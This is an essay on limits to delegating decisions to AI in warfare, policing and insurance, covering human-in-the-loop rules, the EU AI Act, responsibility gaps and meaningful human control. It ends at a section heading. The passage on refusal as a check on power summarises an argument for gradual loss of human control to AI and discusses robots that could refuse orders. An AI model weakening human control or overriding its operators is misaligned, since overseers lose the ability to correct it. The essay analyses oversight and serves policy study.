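# Limits on delegating decisions to AI in policing, the military and critical industries, and how they can be enforced

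## What it means to delegate a decision, and the kinds of limit proposed

An organisation delegates a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) when a machine's output wholly or largely determines the outcome, regardless of who formally signs off on it. Armies delegate decisions when they use software to select targets, police forces when they use it to identify suspects, and insurers, banks and employers when they use it to sort claims, loan applications and job applications. Electricity grids and other essential services also rely on automated control. Governments, campaigners and some AI suppliers have tried to limit such delegation through treaties, statutes, military directives and contracts. These limits come from fields that developed separately, chiefly weapons law, data protection and the engineering psychology of cockpits and control rooms, and the same terms often have different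 meanings across them.

The reasons for delegating are mostly practical. *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early report on autonomous weapons by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, observed that militaries value such systems because they need fewer people, keep soldiers out of danger and respond faster. Speed is still the main argument. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He also pointed to cheap computing and low-cost precision weapons. For an insurer, volume probably matters more. A model can read every claim on the day it arrives, at little cost per file, even where the insurer is short of doctors. It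 also applies the same criteria to each file, which helps where human assessors disagree with one another, but means that any mistake is repeated across similar claims.

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners from fields including energy and defence agreed almost unanimously that human approval is still the usual arrangement, and many expected to loosen it. One from the energy industry described building confidence in a system and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human". A participant in defence surveillance was an exception, because national law there makes people responsible for lethal decisions, which rules out loosening human approval however good the technology becomes. The proposed limits try to stop or steer this loosening, though the evidence for it here is what practitioners expect, not measurement.

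### The steps of a decision

A decision involves several steps, and a rule that treats it as a single event is easy to get round. An influential model of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Adding the review that may come afterwards makes five steps, in which someone or something gathers information, recommends, chooses, carries out the choice and reviews it.

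An organisation can hand over each step separately, and to a different degree. Researchers often rate the degree on a ten-level scale from complete human control to complete machine control. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that carries out the user's choice entirely by itself (level 10) and then only suggests what the user might learn from the data (level 4).

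Weapons policy relies on the same division. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones selected, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, but the operator must select the targets. The Directive defines selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which distinguishes it from the software's task of identifying potential targets. This distinction is workable if the operator examines what the software has found, but if the operator accepts every find, the software is in effect selecting the targets.

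Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a rough division of steps between operators and software in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while software kept the drones on course after they lost the radio signal, identified and prioritised targets by camera, and set off the charge on impact.

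*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) reports evidence that automating the gathering and analysis of information and the execution of a decision brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the choice itself. Leaving the choice to a person seems a sound rule of thumb, but the gathering and analysis determine which options that person has. The person can still refuse an option on the screen, but can hardly pick one that the software has filtered out.

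### Three invented cases

The table follows three invented cases through the five steps. In each of them a person makes the choice, at least on paper.

| Step | The drone | The face match | The medical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Cameras film a stretch of road that an operator has marked out | Software compares a still from a shop's camera with a police photo database | A model reads a claim for three more weeks of rehabilitation after a hip operation |
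| Recommend | Software marks one vehicle as an enemy missile launcher | Software ranks the likenesses and puts one man's name at the top | The model marks the claim "not medically necessary" |
| Choose | The operator approves or refuses the strike | An analyst accepts or rejects the match | A doctor working for the insurer confirms or overturns the rejection |
| Carry out | The drone steers itself into the vehicle | Officers arrest the man | Software sends the refusal letter |
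| Review | A commander watches the footage | A defence lawyer or a court examines the match | The patient appeals |

Suppose the person at the "Choose" step of each case approves everything the system shows. In the drone case, the operator still chooses the road and the hour, but the software alone selects which vehicles to strike. In the medical case, the model decides and the doctor only signs. The model also decides which claims are approved without reaching the doctor.

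The face match is less clear-cut. If the analyst passes on every top-ranked name, the software decides who comes under suspicion, but officers still decide whether to arrest and a prosecutor decides whether to charge. How much they really decide depends on whether they look for other evidence or rely on the match alone.

A person who approves every one of the software's outputs may still be making the decisions, since the outputs may all have been right. The test is whether the person would have refused a wrong one, which a list of approvals cannot show.

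### In, on and out of the loop

Most rules describe the human role in terms of a loop. *Losing Humanity* gave the definitions that much of the weapons debate still uses. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop can do both without human input or interaction.

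The same terms also apply to civilian systems. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that ranks patients in an overcrowded hospital and classes one of them as ineligible for emergency care. In the fully automated version, the patient cannot be admitted. In the on-the-loop version, a nurse who knows the patient's history judges the output wrong and overrides it. In the in-the-loop version, nothing happens until the nurse approves or overrides the output.

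The same machine can run in any of these ways. Just Security reports that the Altius, a drone from the US defence company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, and that the company has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage. If so, the human is in the loop because of procedure and a system setting, and a change of procedure could remove the human without any visible change to the drone.

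Official terms do not correspond exactly to the loop categories. Directive 3000.09 defines an "autonomous weapon system" as any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether or not an operator supervises it. Human Rights Watch's "fully autonomous weapon" excludes properly supervised weapons but includes those with so little supervision that it hardly counts. In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the organisation asked whether one operator managing a dozen such weapons would satisfy the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Directive's wording does not settle this. Usage varies further outside the military. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) treats on-the-loop supervision as suited to low-risk systems, although missile defences also use it.

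The EU's AI Act uses a different phrase, "human oversight". Its Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

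### Approving each case and being able to intervene

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the two main human roles by cause and effect rather than by position. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether the process would still produce an output if the person did nothing.

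The two roles are adjacent on the ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and goes ahead unless vetoed. On the scale this is one more step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind. In the drone case, if the radio link fails just as the vehicle appears on the operator's screen, the drone will not strike under an approval rule but will under a ten-second veto.

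For a single act that nobody can undo, the gate is therefore often the safer choice. But it ensures only that somebody acted before the output took effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. Users approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Working at the gate also gives a person no power over the system as a whole. The insurer's doctor, who sees one claim at a time, may be unable to tell that the model has begun to reject twice as many hip patients as last month, and may have no authority to turn it off if she does notice.

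Unlike the doctor, a colleague who watches the totals and can stop the model can end a run of bad rejections. But he doesn't look at each patient's case beforehand, as the doctor does, and his power to stop the model is useless if he isn't watching or can't act in time. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish between supervising live, reviewing periodically and setting limits in advance. A weekly audit of refused claims helps future patients but not those already refused, whereas a slow review that finishes before the letters go out still counts as live, because it can change the result for the patient concerned. For some actions, people can only set limits in advance. Nobody can overrule a car's emergency braking as it happens, but someone can adjust beforehand how readily the brakes engage.

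*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related role, the human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. This arrangement can handle large numbers of decisions, but harm to individuals is noticed late. The work suggests combining roles according to the stakes, for instance by monitoring the system as a whole and having a person approve each decision that involves more than a certain sum or affects vulnerable people.

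Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run switch under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than a perfunctory gate under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so the test on its wording is whether a person took part. The test under Article 14 is whether a person can oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux's argument is conceptual, with no measurements. Part of it follows from their definition of human oversight as an on-the-loop role, and data protection law already discounts token involvement. They accept that the person who approves each case may also oversee the system, but they treat these as separate jobs and warn that combining them creates a conflict of interest and a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against contrary evidence. They propose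 a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

A rule can require a person's approval without giving that person the power to intervene, or the reverse. Either role can be ineffective if the person lacks information, time or authority.

### Four kinds of limit

The proposed limits differ in which step of a decision they apply to and how much they leave to the machine. The bluntest is a forbidden use, which rules out an application altogether. *Losing Humanity* called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Such a ban would apply however much a weapon had been tested.

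When a decision is reserved, the system may be used but a person makes the choice. Article 14 does this for remote biometric identification, which includes picking a face out of a database from camera footage. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The invented face match is police work, so the two-person rule might not apply, even though a wrong name could lead to an arrest.

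Conditions on use restrict how, where and for how long a system may operate, whether or not a person approves each case. Directive 3000.09, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update in 2026, requires realistic testing and clear procedures for switching functions off. It also requires that a weapon complete its engagement within a timeframe and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't do so, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. These conditions would keep the invented drone on its stretch of road even if the operator approved every vehicle there.

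The remaining kind of limit is a right to challenge the result afterwards. Where the GDPR permits a solely automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22 lets the person affected obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Such a right suits the medical claim fairly well, since an insurer can reverse a refusal and pay, although a patient who needed the three weeks of rehabilitation immediately may already have gone without them. The man named by the software can dispute the match, but he may have spent a night in a cell by then. The right is worthless to the people in the vehicle, so any limit meant to protect them has to take effect before the strike.

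## Why some decisions would be reserved for people: the arguments and the replies

Four arguments support reserving a decision for a person. They concern the mistakes machines make, the difficulty of blaming anyone for them, the dignity of the person affected, and the power that automation gives to whoever controls it. Most of the literature is about weapons, but the arguments also apply, to varying degrees, to arrests, loans and medical claims. They support different limits on delegation, and some would be much weaker if machines improved enough.

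### Reliability

Developers build and test software for conditions they can foresee. Nobody can be sure how it will behave outside those conditions, and war, crime and illness often produce unforeseen situations. Software also repeats its mistakes, whether it is used in drones or to assess insurance claims. A tired operator may mistake one water tanker for a missile launcher, but a fault in recognition software is present in every drone that uses it. According to this argument, a person should decide until someone has shown that the software can make the decision reliably.

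Average accuracy can hide the danger of many machines making the same error at once. Suppose a hundred operators each judge one vehicle a day, and each has a one in a hundred chance of wrongly approving a strike, independently of the others. Together they make about one mistake a day, and they would practically never make ten on the same day. Now suppose that software in a hundred drones replaces them. It fails on only one day in two hundred, but on that day it fails in every drone, because dust has changed how all the vehicles look. The software averages half a mistake a day, fewer than the operators, but on the day it fails it strikes a hundred wrong vehicles, perhaps before anyone has worked out why.

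People are unreliable too, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued for autonomous weapons on these grounds in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, in research that the US Army partly funded. He reasoned that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. Engineers can also build it without fear, anger or the human habit of forcing new information to fit expectations, a habit that researchers believe contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin also expected robots to have better sensors, use information from many sources faster, and report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

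Arkin's standard is that robots comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, better than human soldiers, whose record he calls dismal. If robots met that standard, there might even be a moral duty to use them. But Arkin had only a prototype tested in simulation, and he thought the goal attainable "not soon and not easily". Arkin (2015) proposed confining such weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and to high-intensity wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. He wanted them to work alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until researchers knew whether the humanitarian benefit was real. These restrictions put him closer to the campaigners for a ban than his reputation might suggest.

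In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, a study of autonomous weapons for the United Nations, Christof Heyns (2013) accepted part of Arkin's case, that a frightened soldier may shoot a stranger at once, while a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. But Heyns thought a robot would struggle to tell whether someone was wounded or surrendering, or whether a civilian had joined the fighting, since these judgments often require interpreting a person's behavior. Engineers may remove some of the obstacles he listed, such as poor sensors. Realistic tests are needed to show whether they can remove the others, and neither man had such tests.

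Even if a machine had better judgement than a soldier, an army could give the soldier the machine's advice and leave the decision to the soldier. Arkin himself mentions advisory systems as an alternative. This works only if soldier and machine together do better than the machine alone, which is doubtful. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of over a hundred studies in which combinations of people and machines did worse than the better of the two alone.

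The reliability argument therefore supports testing systems and limiting where and how widely they run more directly than it supports a permanent role for a person. Someone who relied on that argument alone would have to drop the requirement for human approval once the machine performed better without it.

### Responsibility

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines upset the usual way of assigning blame. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning in use, however, changes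 the rules by which it operates. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Neither the maker nor anyone else could have predicted this, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

The argument applies less well to many current systems. Wilson and colleagues note that deployed decision systems generally do not learn as they run, so a supplier can test the same version a customer will use. Matthias also points out that testers can watch how a neural network, a program trained on examples, responds to chosen inputs but cannot look inside it for a list of what it has learned, and this is still true of these systems.

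Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and that killing without such responsibility treats the enemy as vermin. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, even though it has not malfunctioned and its orders were clear. He argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it has since learned to act in ways they could not foresee. The officer who sent the aircraft did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the guilt. He concludes that using the weapons would be unethical.

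The usual military reply is that the commander is responsible, as with any other weapon. Shells may land off target, and the officer who orders the barrage accepts that risk. Arkin takes this view because a machine has no moral agency and a human must always answer for its use. Sparrow accepts the comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but thinks it fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer then risks punishment for something outside his control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". Consent makes the arrangement fairer to the officer, but it may not make the officer guilty of a war crime, because guilt normally depends on what the accused knew and intended.

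Where the harm is mainly financial, liability can fill most of the gap without settling who was to blame. Matthias observes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Similarly, a law could make an insurer pay for every wrongful refusal, whether a doctor or a model caused it. Such a law would have to be passed, however, and the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Wilson and colleagues report that even under the draft, claimants would have found it difficult to prove causation. The draft also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave organisations a reason to claim they had a human in the loop.

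The responsibility gap seems to be more a failure to assign responsibility than a fixed property of learning machines. Whoever decides to deploy the system can usually find out how often it fails and in what conditions. But a commander could take every reasonable precaution and the machine could still bomb the surrendering soldiers. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidental deaths in war, but objects to weapons whose nature makes such deaths typical. The force of his objection therefore depends largely on how predictable the machine is. A rule that names the person responsible for the system before it is deployed would address much of the concern, even if that person did not approve each strike.

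### The moral crumple zone

Putting a person into the process can worsen how blame is assigned. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes cases where the public or the courts blame a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

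One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of feedwater. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and turned off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

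Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. Press coverage and part of the official inquiry focused on the operators. Elish accepts that they made the accident worse. But they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a pipe.

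The doctor in the invented medical case could end up in the same position. If she has a minute for each file and sees only the model's summary, the insurer can still point to her signature when a patient sues. The United Nations report describes a military version, in which a supervisor has the power to override a weapon, but the weapon acts within nanoseconds on information the supervisor may be unable to see. Wilson and colleagues cite Green's earlier warning that oversight policies of this kind let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. A rule that requires only a signature would probably produce more misplaced blame, so the responsibility argument supports human approval only where the approver can change the outcome.

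### Dignity

Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it never hit the wrong target and a general answered for everything it did. They argue that anyone who kills, jails or ruins a person owes that person some consideration of what the act means, and that software cannot give it. A program can calculate whether a shape is a vehicle or whether a score falls below a threshold, but it has no grasp of death or ruin, so in their view it should not make the decision, however accurate it is. Heyns made this argument when he urged the UN Human Rights Council to call for a moratorium. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quoted him as saying that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not hold powers of life and death over humans.

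In court, the same idea takes the form of due process. A defendant can argue that a rule doesn't fit the case, but the argument is useful only if someone hearing it can understand it and act on it.

But the victim seems to gain nothing from having a careless human make the decision. A pilot who bombs from high altitude may give no thought to the people below. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, locates the dispute in whether a weapon conveys respect for the enemy, and holds that the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is an illusion. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes a basic test that looks only at conduct. An attack in a just war passes if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and keeps incidental harm to them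 to a minimum. A machine that acted as a responsible soldier would could pass, regardless of what it understood. The test leaves open whether any machine can do this.

A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the careless pilot did wrong. He had a duty to think about the people below, and others can reproach him for neglecting it, whereas a program has no such duty. This difference does not help the people killed, but the argument concerns what killers owe their victims as well as what the victims experience.

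Another argument is that people can show mercy. The United Nations report says that decisions over life and death may require compassion, which humans might have and robots do not. A soldier may spare an enemy he could legally shoot, while a machine following its rules would fire. But Arkin describes soldiers who kill out of revenge, so the possibility of mercy does not show that people are safer facing human soldiers than machines.

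It is hard to say how closely somebody must consider each victim. If every death requires individual attention, the argument rules out ordinary artillery as well as autonomous weapons. If an officer only has to weigh the attack as a whole, then one who sends an autonomous weapon against a column of tanks in open desert may have done so. The argument seems stronger for prison or deportation, where the state has the person in front of it and time to listen, and weak for a small loan. Where the argument applies, it supports reserving the decision for someone who has enough time to think about the individual, which requires more than approving names from a list.

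### Refusal as a check on power

A ruler who wants to arrest ten thousand protesters, or a landlord who wants to evict the tenants of a thousand flats, needs other people's cooperation, and those people can refuse, stall, resign or talk to a journalist. A ruler who expects this may never give the order. If machines do the watching, sorting and shooting, a few people can do what once took thousands, and that restraint largely disappears. For example, an officer planning a coup would normally have to win over the troops, but not if his force consisted of drones he controlled.

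Heyns warned that states could use autonomous weapons against domestic enemies and to suppress demonstrations. His United Nations report also describes how people's aversion to dying, losing relatives and killing others restrains foreign wars. If machines did the fighting, the public might lose interest, and the use of force might become a largely financial or diplomatic question.

The check can also weaken without anyone planning it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues on a gradual loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI spreads step by step, the economy, culture and the state can each drift away from what people want because of their internal incentives, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The argument is theoretical and concerns whole societies,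 but the same mechanism could operate on a small scale. An agency that replaces its clerks purely to save money still loses the people who might have refused an abusive instruction.

People may be a weak check on abuse, since soldiers and officials have often gone along with it. Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes outside pressure to produce a high body count. Machines might even prevent some abuses. The United Nations report notes that robots would not torture civilians unless someone programmed them to, and could leave a digital trail for investigators.

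Automation may reduce the crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative while making it easier for a leader to order crimes, because machines can be programmed to commit them. Refusal can be valuable even when it is rare. Suppose an order needs a hundred people and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the order needs only five people, the chance is about 77%. But people copy one another, so unanimous obedience is more common than in this calculation. One refusal also seldom stops an operation, though it may expose it.

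Engineers could try to build machines that can refuse orders. The United Nations report mentions Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a robot's attacks within the law. But one of the objections Arkin lists to his programme is that armed forces may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse an order. Whoever controls the software could also remove this safeguard from every machine with one update, whereas a thousand soldiers would each have to agree to carry out an order.

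Refusal can also do harm, as when police officers refuse to protect an unpopular minority or clerks obstruct a lawful reform. The argument depends on the assumption that people's ability to obstruct prevents more harm under an abusive government than it causes under a decent one. This seems reasonable where the orders involve violence, but less obvious for routine administration.

Requiring one person to approve each case does little to preserve this check, because one loyal operator might approve a thousand arrests a day. The argument supports banning some uses, such as turning autonomous weapons on a state's own population, or requiring enough people to be involved that some of them could object.

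### If machines did better than people

Suppose careful tests showed that the hypothetical drone made half as many wrongful strikes as human crews and had no disastrous days. The reliability argument would favour delegation, and a rule requiring an operator's approval might lead to more deaths. Concern about responsibility would shrink, because a commander who can predict what a weapon will do can more fairly be held responsible for using it. The dignity objection would remain, since the software still wouldn't understand what it was doing to the people in the vehicle. The threat to the check on power would grow, because a state can replace more soldiers with a drone that works well.

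The balance is different for the medical claim. If the insurer's model made fewer mistakes than its doctors, compensation and a prompt appeal to a doctor would answer most of the concerns about error and blame. Dignity would matter less than it does in a killing, though it would still matter if a refusal left the patient unable to walk. But once the doctors had stopped reading claims, hardly anyone inside the company would be able to notice or object if managers set the model to refuse more of them.

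## What makes human control meaningful

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 paper on British weapons policy by Article 36, a British campaigning organisation. Article 36 demanded that an attack meet three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects, and the reason for treating a particular object as a target. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

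A thought experiment from the same debate explains the word "meaningful". Someone sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. This would satisfy a rule that merely required a human in the loop, even though that person knows nothing about the targets. Real operators can come close to this. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics thought it too loose to require only an operator "in the kill chain" because the system limits what the operator knows, time is short, and the way a screen presents information can bias the choice.

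"Meaningful human control" became a major theme in May 2014, when governments discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts specific kinds of weapons. At those talks, a group of experts called the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed a stricter version. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and a way to call off the attack quickly.

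Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, replied that almost no weapon in history would pass. Armies have attacked without a full view of the target area since the catapult, and nobody could stop a sling stone after releasing it. They looked instead at how forces use weapons now. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but still judges whether to fire. A pilot on a planned strike may have had no part in choosing the target, because lawyers, staff and commanders chose it beforehand.

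Horowitz and Scharre derived three components of meaningful human control from such cases. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful, though no single person needs the complete picture. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained, so that they have effective control. Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armies already use without controversy, so those weapons predictably meet the standard. It could identify new weapons that fall below current practice, but it offers little to anyone who thinks current practice is too loose.

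They also describe a disagreement about the purpose of meaningful human control. Some people see it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing law of war. Others want it to be a further requirement, so that a weapon that obeyed every existing rule would still be illegal if no person controlled it. The second position needs support from something like the dignity argument, because otherwise better software could make the extra requirement pointless. CNAS (2015) left open whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

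### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers from Delft University of Technology, tried to define the phrase "meaningful human control" precisely. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man may know that he should go out to help someone in the street but be unable to, because his phobia does not respond to that reason. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on chance. They treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

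The first condition is tracking. A system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software and machinery stands between a person and the result. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which concerns what someone would believe if the facts were different. Suppose a commander uses a sensor to find out whether children are present at a target. The sensor tracks the facts if two statements are true:

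- If no children were present, the sensor would not report children.
- If children were present, the sensor would report them.

A good record does not prove that a system meets this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies and made no mistakes, but did so by relying on the snow in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking does not require perfection either, so somebody has to decide how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

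To meet this condition, the system must track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the figures at the target turned out to be armed men rather than children, and this gave the commander a reason to change the plan, the system would have to change its behaviour too.

The relevant reasons can belong to designers, programmers or legislators rather than the operator, so a system may ignore its operator and still be under meaningful human control. A system under such control may also serve bad goals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept both consequences, and add that people can disagree about whether a system meets the condition because they disagree about whose reasons are relevant.

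The second condition, tracing, is that the system's actions must always be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate it and who understood the system and their own role well enough to answer for the outcome. That person may have made the important decision much earlier. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

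Responsibility for what a complex machine does may trace back to several people. A pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system ought to check, before flying, that the system will let him do his duty in an emergency. He cannot inspect every part, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them was careless, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers must not build systems that make the pilot's check impossible. On this view, the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described must be closed in advance. If no one in the chain could answer for what a system does, the system is not under meaningful human control, and under Article 36's principle nobody should use it to apply force.

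### The person who oversees

The Delft conditions give employers little guidance on whom to appoint to watch a system or what that person needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the individual overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

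Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. An overseer lacks this power if the stop button is broken or if nobody in the workplace acts on their objections. Sterz and colleagues call such options "pseudo-options". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would avert it, which may require knowledge of the law or local customs as well as of the machine.

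Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Alcohol or lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Speed alone doesn't rule it out, since Sterz and colleagues say a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures someone, still has self-control. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, but use them to mark down applicants of colour.

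According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so being effective means having both this responsibility and fitting intentions. Conversely, an overseer who lacks power or knowledge is not responsible for the harm, regardless of what she signed. This supports Elish's complaint that operators take the blame for systems they barely controlled.

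People in that position seem to see it similarly. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, and people can feel blameless when they are at fault.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to Sterz and colleagues, in the form of a list. Under Article 14(4), the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances:

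- (a) to understand the system's capacities and limits properly and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) to interpret its output correctly;
- (d) to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

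Points (a) and (c) concern epistemic access, while (d) and (e) concern causal power. Sterz and colleagues found little in the list about the overseer's intentions and nothing about understanding the system's inputs, which can matter as much as understanding its output. The list also omits time. Article 26(2) partly fills these gaps by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

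| Account | What it demands | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Adequate information; a positive human action to start the attack; accountability | Testing; a way to stop the weapon after launch |
| ICRAC (2014) | Full awareness of the target area; time to deliberate; a quick way to call off the attack | Any allowance for weapons that nobody can recall |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed, conscious decisions; enough information to act lawfully; tested weapons and trained operators | A minimum time to decide; approval of each target; a power to abort |
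| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | A system that responds to the relevant facts and human reasons; at least one person who can answer for the outcome | A particular operator; a rule for deciding whose reasons are relevant |
| Sterz and colleagues | An overseer with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions | How much of each is enough; how good the system itself must be |
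| Article 14(4), AI Act | A system whose overseers can understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop it, and stay alert to automation bias | Time; the overseer's intentions; understanding of inputs |

### A gun with ten seconds to fire

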